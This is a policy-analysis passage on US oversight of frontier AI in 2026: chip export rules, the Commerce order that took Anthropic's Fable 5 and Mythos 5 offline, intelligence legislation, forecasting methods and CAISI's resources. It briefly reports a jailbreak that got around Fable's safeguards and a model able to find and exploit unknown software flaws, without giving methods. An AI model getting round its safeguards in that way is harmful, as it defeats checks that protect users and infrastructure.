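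The replacement rule aims to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power on chips that they could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as closing a way around existing chip controls. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China and certain other countries. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

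The rule could also give the government new information. According to Holland & Knight, an exporter must be able to show how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the restricted use. A customer could still hide its ownership or rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres.

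### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals worldwide. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

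The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known software flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the Commerce Department about jailbreaks.

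BIS head Jeffrey Kessler defended the decision before a House committee in July, saying it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. The government has not published an evaluation that would settle the disagreement with Anthropic.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. In late June it allowed about 100 American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered their foreign employees, according to the letter quoted by Tech Policy Press. On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision publicly, according to Fortune (2026). He wrote in a letter seen by Reuters and cited by DW that the controls were lifted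 because Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government.

The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department often sends such letters about chip sales to China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Kessler testified that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, do not have to approve these letters, and that there was no interagency review of this one.

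The order's legal basis is uncertain. Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in a limited set of countries, but restricted foreigners from every country. It also argues that using a model may not count as an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, architecture or source code. In 2016 BIS itself explained that potential access to technology is not a release.

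Commerce could reply that distillation lets a user extract the model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that computers run. An engineer can laboriously recover some of the source code this way, but the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison favours Anthropic, although large-scale distillation may be easier than reconstructing a complex program. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

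The order was much more effective at restricting a product than at protecting research. It did nothing to secure the weights, and it cut off American customers as well as foreign ones. Read literally, it also barred foreign staff from safety work on the models and excluded Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Kessler nevertheless told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary review created by Executive Order 14409.

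### Secrecy orders, classification and trade secrets

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office withholds a patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret if a defence agency decides that disclosure would harm national security. An order normally lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it, and most of the about 6,000 orders in force are renewals. In 1978 the office imposed an order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, and withdrew it after protests.

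The government can issue a secrecy order only if someone applies for a patent. A developer that keeps a training method to itself has no reason to apply, so secrecy orders are more relevant to chip designs than to algorithms.

Classification has a similar gap. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. They can classify the results of an NSA test, but ordinarily not a company's own research notes. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design no matter who produces it. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it would have to define what to restrict in a field where the same methods improve both chatbots and cyberattacks. Developers would also have to take staff without security clearances, including most of their foreign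 researchers, off the restricted work.

Trade-secret law directly protects private research that is valuable and that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, a thief can face up to ten years in prison, or up to 15 for intending to benefit a foreign government or an organisation it controls. The law applies less clearly to distillation than to Ding's copying, because federal law allows reverse engineering and developers sell their models' answers to anyone who pays. There is a stronger case against a company that opens thousands of accounts under false names, because the law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret.

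### Fundamental research

Since 1985, US policy under President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) has been to keep the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government should classify the work instead of creating looser restrictions. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research, which companies keep secret for commercial reasons.

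The policy followed a dispute over Soviet spying. In 1982 about 100 papers were withdrawn from an engineering conference in San Diego because the Defense Department objected. A National Academy of Sciences panel then found that very little of the technology the Soviet Union had obtained came from open scientific communication.

Export rules contain a matching exemption for research intended for publication. A university group that studies a downloadable model and plans to publish can include foreign students without applying for licences. A method that OpenAI develops and keeps secret does not qualify. The exemption therefore protects safety research done outside AI companies but leaves most frontier research open to export controls.

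If a university researcher studies an unreleased model under an access agreement that lets the developer block publication permanently, her work may no longer count as fundamental research. The developer can instead require a brief review to remove secrets it supplied, which does not end the exemption for fundamental research.

### The 2027 intelligence bill

The Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027, S. 4615, would give the government a larger role in protecting developers. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes these changes:

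| Section | What it would do |
|---|---|
| 606 | Set up an intelligence community counterintelligence office inside the Commerce Department |
| 701 | Start a three-year NSA pilot to share intelligence and threat information with frontier developers |
| 704 | Open an NSA research test bed to companies and academics, including for tests of models before deployment |
| 709 | Require an intelligence analysis at least 90 days before Commerce grants a licence to export AI technology |
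| 810 | Treat any business based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as a "foreign instrumentality" in economic espionage cases |
| 811 | Extend US jurisdiction over trade-secret crimes, and make it a crime to send trade secrets abroad without authorisation or to incite their theft |

The NSA pilot could help because a developer sees only attacks on its own systems and may not know which foreign service is behind them. The Congressional Research Service notes that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 already directs the NSA and other agencies to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. Some of this work can therefore begin without the bill.

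In its report, the committee also tells counterintelligence officials and the FBI to develop a strategy for exchanging information with AI developers. Developers could voluntarily report foreign attempts to copy a model's abilities, and some AI researchers might get faster security clearances or one-time access to secret briefings. The developers' reports would also help with forecasting. If a Chinese developer sent a model millions of questions about programming and few about mathematics, analysts would learn which abilities the developer wanted to improve.

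The Commerce office could matter more if Congress passes a reporting law, because most pending bills would send developers' filings to the Commerce Department.

Section 709 could be a heavy burden. The November chip rule created many new licence requirements, and even harmless sales would face a 90-day wait if Congress defined "AI technology" broadly. If Commerce again required licences for access to a model, the wait would be more than four times as long as the Anthropic shutdown. The analyses would give intelligence agencies a regular reason to study how AI exports affect foreign capabilities.

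The trade-secret changes would make some prosecutions easier. Currently, prosecutors who accuse someone of stealing to benefit a Chinese company must tie the theft to the Chinese government or show that the government substantially controls the company. Under section 810, they would only have to show that the company is located in China. This would treat an independent start-up in Shanghai like a state laboratory, and Chinese-born scientists may fear more suspicion. The harsher law also wouldn't make theft easier to detect, which is the main difficulty.

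S. 4615 had not become law by 5 December 2026. The committee reported the bill on 20 May and filed its report on 5 August, which LegiScan's *US SB4615* (2026) listed as the latest action in early September. Vance's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026) reports that the House Intelligence Committee approved its own bill on 20 July. Negotiators could still drop or rewrite any of the Senate's provisions.

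Congress passed the previous year's version as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 18 December 2025. The bill could still pass the same way, but Congress was still arguing over the 2027 defence act on 5 December, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

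### China's restrictions

China also tries to stop knowledge from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that American authorities might detain them and use them in negotiations. The Information, a technology news site, reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel and held their passports.

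Chinese officials have also applied export controls to AI companies. In 2020 they added personalised recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that companies need permission to export, which gave them influence over any sale of TikTok. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company founded by Chinese engineers, complied with export law. The Financial Times reported in March that China had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country.

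Foreign analysts have also lost some of their written sources. In April 2023, CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off many foreign subscribers from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. CSET and similar groups read these sources to find out what Chinese laboratories are working on.

Chinese companies still release the weights of many of their best models, so foreigners can test the models, but they find it harder to talk to the people who made them or read those people's earlier work.

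### When the government holds the secrets

The Congressional Research Service warns that the sensitive model details and cyber threat data gathered under Executive Order 14409 could make federal systems a target. It adds that companies that join the voluntary review may face more probing questions about architecture and training data, and their answers would give a thief more to steal.

Hackers have obtained information held by the US government before. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the emails of the commerce secretary, whose department includes BIS and CAISI.

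A breach in January 2024 is an even closer parallel. Hackers got into a Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency system where chemical plants had filed compulsory reports on their hazardous materials and security plans. The agency said it had encrypted the data and found no evidence that the hackers had taken any, but it warned companies that the hackers might have seen their filings. A similar system for AI could hold a description of how each developer guards its model weights.

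If officials collected nothing, they would avoid this risk but depend on what companies choose to publish. They can reduce the risk by asking for less information. The table below shows how they could treat five items that a reporting law might cover.

| Item | Value to a rival | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute used last year | Low: outsiders already estimate it | Publish |
| Share of research done by AI | Moderate: shows how far automation has gone | Collect in confidence; publish an industry trend later |
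| Test scores of unreleased models | Moderate: shows what is possible | Collect in confidence; publish after release |
| How a new training method works | High: lets a rival copy it | Leave out; let inspectors ask on site if necessary |
| How the company protects its weights | High: would guide a thief | Inspect on site; keep only the conclusion |

The survey BIS proposed in 2024 would have asked companies for written answers about how they secure model weights. On-site inspections would give officials better evidence, because they could see whether a company followed its own procedures. Inspections would also avoid creating a central description of security measures that could be stolen. However, they would cost more, and inspectors would need protection from foreign recruiters.

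A small office could store the collected figures on a classified network, encrypt each company's filing separately and log everyone who opens one. An intruder who got into one filing would not automatically get the rest. But strict storage makes the data harder to use. If CAISI's testers or the analysts who study China cannot see the filings, the government may be unable to make the comparisons that justified collecting them.

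With so few companies reporting, delaying publication protects them better than combining their figures. If the government published an industry trend a year late, forecasters could still extrapolate from it, but rivals would learn only how far the leading companies had got a year earlier.

Secrecy also hinders researchers outside the government. Epoch AI estimates training compute less accurately when developers stop reporting it, and independent safety researchers cannot check claims about models they are not allowed to study. Restrictions on foreigners could also drive away talent. In 1950 American officials withdrew the security clearance of Tsien Hsue-shen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because they suspected him of communism. Five years later they let him go to China, where he led the country's missile programme.

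If rivals already know most general facts about how AI improves, as the Institute for Progress believes, secrecy hides those facts only from the public. It is hard to judge what rivals know, especially since the company that holds a secret has the most reason to overstate its value. The government could avoid some of these arguments by publishing filings after two years unless the developer showed that a particular item would still help a rival. If Chinese developers are about eight months behind, as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4, they will rarely learn much from a two-year-old figure.

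## From reports to forecasts and decisions

Reports describe what developers have already done, so officials have to estimate what comes next before acting on a report. They can extend past trends, model the inputs to research, ask panels of experts, or watch for warning signs chosen in advance.

### Trends, models, panels and warning signs

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, does this with "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. It then estimates when the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI:

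months remaining = D × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

U₀ is today's uplift, U₁ is the uplift at the milestone and D is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, sets U₀ to 2, U₁ to 20 and D to five months, which gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. The table below keeps his values for U₁ and D and varies U₀.

| Today's uplift | Basis | Months to the milestone |
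|---|---|---|
| 4 | Average answer in an Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 |
| 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study | 33 |

The highest and lowest figures give dates 20 months apart, and both have known faults. Employees probably overestimate their own speedup, while METR thought its study understated the effect because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A verified speedup figure from each company would narrow the range more than fitting a more sophisticated curve would.

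The AI Futures Project's full model is meant to explain the trend in terms of research inputs. It combines human programmers and AI agents into a total amount of coding labour, then calculates how fast that labour and compute raise effective compute, and how much the better AI speeds up the next round of research. The group recently added the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from a new algorithm, which made very sudden acceleration less likely in the model's forecasts.

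Officials can use such a model to estimate what would happen if a policy cut the compute available for research, which they cannot do with a simple trend line. But the model also has more parts that could be wrong. An earlier version put the arrival of a superhuman coder in December 2028. Eli Lifland, another of the group's forecasters, chose 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes, and he now thinks that date was closer. As of August 2026, the group had not updated some of the model's inputs since the previous December. Quarterly reports on compute would supply more recent data.

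Expert panels are useful for questions that have no trend to extend. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists estimated when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a median of 2047.

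These dates are much later than the AI Futures Project's, partly because automating programming is easier than outperforming professionals in every desk job. An official who hears that "AI is 20 years away" should ask which milestone the forecaster means.

Warning indicators, like those that intelligence agencies use for foreign threats, do not predict when an event will happen. Combinations of indicators are more informative than single figures. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if a company relied more on AI for high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in AI-generated research. Either change alone could have an innocent explanation. For example, reviewers might find more defects because they are reviewing more carefully.

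Someone also has to notice the sign and pass it on. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* lists company staff, government testers, contractors and independent researchers as the likely "finders" of a dangerous capability. Only some of these finders have a duty to tell the government.

### How recent forecasts have fared

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress for the coming year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median answers with the outcomes.

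| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon revised to 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%, soon revised to 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
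| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted AI performance on mathematics and research tasks well but badly underestimated hacking scores and revenue. Some had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores, so they were predicting what companies would disclose as well as what AI could do. Under a reporting requirement, officials would see the scores whether or not companies published them.

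The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Forecasts are often graded with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). These three score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the least accurate forecast, the 30%, was on one of the most dangerous subjects.

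Most of the respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But more cautious forecasters have also underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants, and 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters underestimated it by more (Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*).

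*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, by predicting faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70% to 90%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel shows how quickly missing information can make a forecast obsolete. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best measured AI model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert thought this figure would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

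Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of that model since 24 February. The panel did not have this information in late April, but officials could have had it in March if a law had required the company to run METR's test on internal models and report the score.

### What a reported jump should change

Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that AI progress is accelerating and an 80% chance that it is steady. A developer then reports a jump in the share of its research that AI carries out. Officials judge that the chance of such a report in any quarter is 0.6 if progress is accelerating and 0.2 if it is steady, since a company might have run one unusual project or changed how it counts. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of acceleration:

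(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 = 43%

The jump is three times as likely if progress is accelerating as it is if progress is steady, but steady progress is still more likely overall because it was so much more likely before the jump.

Suppose companies sometimes hide such jumps, so that the chance of a report under acceleration falls from 0.6 to 0.4. A report then raises the probability of acceleration to only 33% (0.08 / 0.24). Officials also learn less from a quarter with no reported jump, which lowers the probability from 20% to only 16%, compared with 11% when reports are honest.

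Whether that difference matters depends on the decision. A precaution such as speeding up repairs to government software might cost $40 million, prevent $100 million of damage if progress is accelerating, and prevent none if progress is steady. Officials should pay for it only if the probability of acceleration is above 40%. The last row of the table assumes that inspectors can rule out most of the misleading jumps, which cuts the chance of a report when progress is steady from 0.2 to 0.05.

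| Quality of reports | Probability after a reported jump | Do officials act? | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 20% (no new evidence) | No | $20 million |
| Companies hide some jumps | 33% | No | $20 million |
| Honest but unchecked | 43% | Yes | $19.2 million |
| Honest and checked | 75% | Yes | $14.4 million |

With honest, unchecked reports, officials pay $40 million in the 28% of cases where the reports show a jump, an average cost of $11.2 million across all cases. In another 8% of cases, progress accelerates without a reported jump and causes $100 million of damage, which adds $8 million to the average.

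In this example, reports that companies can manipulate are worth nothing, because officials would make the same decision without them. Honest reports save $0.8 million on average, and checking them raises the saving to $5.6 million. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding false alarms, which an agency worried only about concealment might neglect. The result would change if the precaution cost only $30 million, because even the less reliable report would then justify taking it.

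The hardest numbers to supply are 0.6 and 0.2, which officials would have to guess at first. After several years of filings, they could count how often a reported jump came before a real acceleration, just as weather forecasters check how often it rained on days when they forecast rain.

### What officials knew about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic trained a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company was worried enough to review an early version's behaviour for 24 hours before staff began using it widely on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). It announced the model publicly on 7 April, six weeks later.

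Officials had at least two possible sources of information during those weeks. In late March Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post that described the model as "a step change" and warned about its effect on cybersecurity (Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). Anthropic also briefed senior officials on what the model could do. It told Platformer that the officials included staff at CAISI and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect power plants, banks and other essential services. Anthropic had no federal duty to give the briefings, and its public statement did not date them.

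About a week before Anthropic announced Mythos, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of leading technology companies to question them about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks (Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026)). It is not publicly known whether Mythos prompted the call. In the week of the launch, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of bank chiefs to warn them about the model, according to RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* reported that the government also asked banks that had access to the model to search their own systems for flaws.

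The most senior officials heard in time to warn the banks, but the agencies that had to do the detailed work were less well served. By the day of the announcement, many of Anthropic's partners had been using the model for several weeks (Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026)). Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA still had no access two weeks later, though the NSA was using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and the president had proposed cutting up to $707 million from its next budget. Axios could not establish whether this turmoil had contributed to the delay.

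CISA reportedly still lacked access in June, though it was expected soon. Defense One (2026) reported that by then federal technology managers were privately complaining that the White House cyber office had not told them enough about how to use the model. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin issued on 28 April, three weeks after the announcement, gave the wrong release date.

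A reporting requirement could have brought forward the first warning, perhaps to late February, but it would not by itself have given CISA the model or the people to use it.

### CAISI's budget and influence

Forecasts and tests need staff, and CAISI has few. It received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, although models had become far more capable. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill would double this to $20 million. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.

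Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis of the Institute for Progress estimated the cost task by task. Their plan has 184 staff and a budget of up to $84 million a year:

- $24.6 million to develop tests and standards;
- $13.7 million to monitor AI continuously and run the tests;
- $10.2 million to share findings and work with companies and other countries;
- $3.5 million to bring in specialists;
- the rest for computing, contracts and other staff.

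The $84 million estimate averages about $457,000 for each of the 184 posts, including computing. At that rate, CAISI's present budget would cover about 22 of them. The institute's later report on research automation calls the $84 million a minimum. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* suggests $67 million to $155 million a year for an enlarged centre, plus at least $155 million to set it up. These figures are tiny compared with what frontier developers spend. Recruiting staff may be harder than finding the money, because the people CAISI needs can earn far more in industry.

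Money would not give CAISI influence either. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April after four days in the job, partly because the White House was hostile to Anthropic. In June CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's new models days before the government forced them offline. Transformer says the results had little effect on the decision, which was made by people competing for the president's attention. Jeffrey Kessler testified that the order was based on an evaluation, but officials can cite a test that did not change their minds.

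Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer notes that the developers' own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The comparison may be unfair to CAISI, which can pass on findings in secret. Still, outsiders can see more of the British institute's analysis, including the four-month doubling estimate that ministers passed on to businesses in April.

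The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Like CAISI, it has no direct power to regulate, so its influence seems to come from these connections and from the quality of its work.

### Which agency should lead

Executive Order 14409 put the NSA in charge of deciding which models need a cyber review. The Institute for Progress would instead make the Commerce Department the lead agency for frontier AI, with CAISI supplying tests and analysis to everyone else.

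| Body | Role in the institute's plan |
|---|---|
| CAISI | Test models, follow research and advise other agencies |
| NSA | Help companies and agencies with security, and track AI-driven attacks |
| CISA | Manage risks to civilian computer systems, with the NSA |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Manage biological risks |
| Treasury | Manage risks to banks and markets |

The NSA would also tell CAISI how much AI helps its own codebreakers. This evidence would be valuable because it comes from real work and no company could supply it.

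Commerce is the better choice for forecasting. Most pending bills would send developers' reports there, and it already holds export licence files and employs semiconductor specialists. The NSA knows more about hacking, but an agency that sees AI mainly as a weapon might pay too little attention to faster research until that research produced a weapon. Splitting the work between agencies is also risky. In the Mythos episode, one agency had the model while another was responsible for protecting power plants.

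The institute also proposes giving CAISI a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet, and stationing some CAISI staff inside AI companies. CAISI's staff now have to report informally to a White House office. This gets findings there more directly, but leaves no record if someone alters one on the way. Sending the same written assessment to the White House and to the relevant committees of Congress would make findings harder to alter.

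### Warnings that come too late or change nothing

Whittlestone and Clark argued in 2021 that governments with better information could act earlier and with a lighter touch. The warning to American banks is a small example in their favour, since officials told the banks what to look for without passing a law or banning anything.

Other evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. Weinbaum and Tellis write that the government was largely unprepared for Mythos, despite more than a year of warnings that AI was approaching its level of hacking ability. More such reports would probably not have helped, because the warnings gave no date and no agency had to respond to them.

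Politics can also determine whom officials listen to. When Mythos appeared, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was fighting that in court. Officials who distrust a company may dismiss its warnings as marketing, and officials who want to punish it may seize on a minor flaw. In June, officials quickly received the report that users could get around Fable's safeguards, and they may have overreacted to it.

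Better information is therefore most likely to help where an agency can check it and someone knows beforehand what to do with it. It helps least when officials have to work out a response while companies, the press and rival departments argue about what happened.

### Agreeing on responses in advance

The government took eight weeks after the Mythos announcement to issue an executive order on testing, and over eight more weeks to finish the framework. By then, if the British estimate was right, cyber capabilities had almost doubled again. If officials had agreed on a response beforehand, they could have used that time to carry it out.

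The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to write guidelines for this purpose, with advice from AI companies, chip makers and outside testers. The guidelines would set thresholds for unacceptable risk in automated research, specify how much human oversight each kind of work needs, and attach "if-then" commitments to particular levels of capability. If a threshold were crossed, the government and companies would consider moving chips and staff from the riskiest research to serving customers, improving safety or strengthening defences against new threats. The guidelines would also include plans to keep the companies commercially viable during such a shift.

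Thresholds might also make agreement easier, because sceptics who think research will never accelerate that much have little to lose from a rule that would apply only if it did. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the government to support ways to "pace" automated AI development. The institute sees planning as the main benefit of the guidelines and does not want anyone to commit to following them exactly.

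If crossing a threshold only starts a discussion, officials under commercial or political pressure can delay action by prolonging it. But a rule that automatically halted research could do great damage after a false alarm. The table below builds on the earlier probability example to show one way to divide the responses. Its figures are invented and start again from a 20% chance of acceleration.

| Signal | Probability of acceleration | Possible response |
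|---|---|---|
| One unchecked jump | 43% | Inspectors check the company's logs; CAISI briefs a cabinet official |
| Unchecked jumps in two quarters running | 69% | Agencies speed up software repairs and test the company's internal models |
| One jump that inspectors have confirmed | 75% | The president's advisers decide within a week whether to ask for limits on the research |

The 69% figure assumes that the two reports are independent evidence. If the company made the same counting error both times, the second report adds almost no evidence, and officials' estimate should stay close to 43%. That is a good reason to send inspectors after the first report.

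The inexpensive responses in the first two rows could be automatic, because inspections and software repairs are useful even if the alarm is false. Limits on research should require a decision by an official who answers to voters. Congress could require that official to give written reasons for refusing to act, so that a later inquiry could tell whether the warning never reached the official or was ignored.

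Companies could game these thresholds like any other reported figure, so officials would need several measures for each threshold. Officials would also have to revise the thresholds as their record of past jumps grew, ideally on fixed dates, so that nobody could raise a threshold just before a company crossed it.
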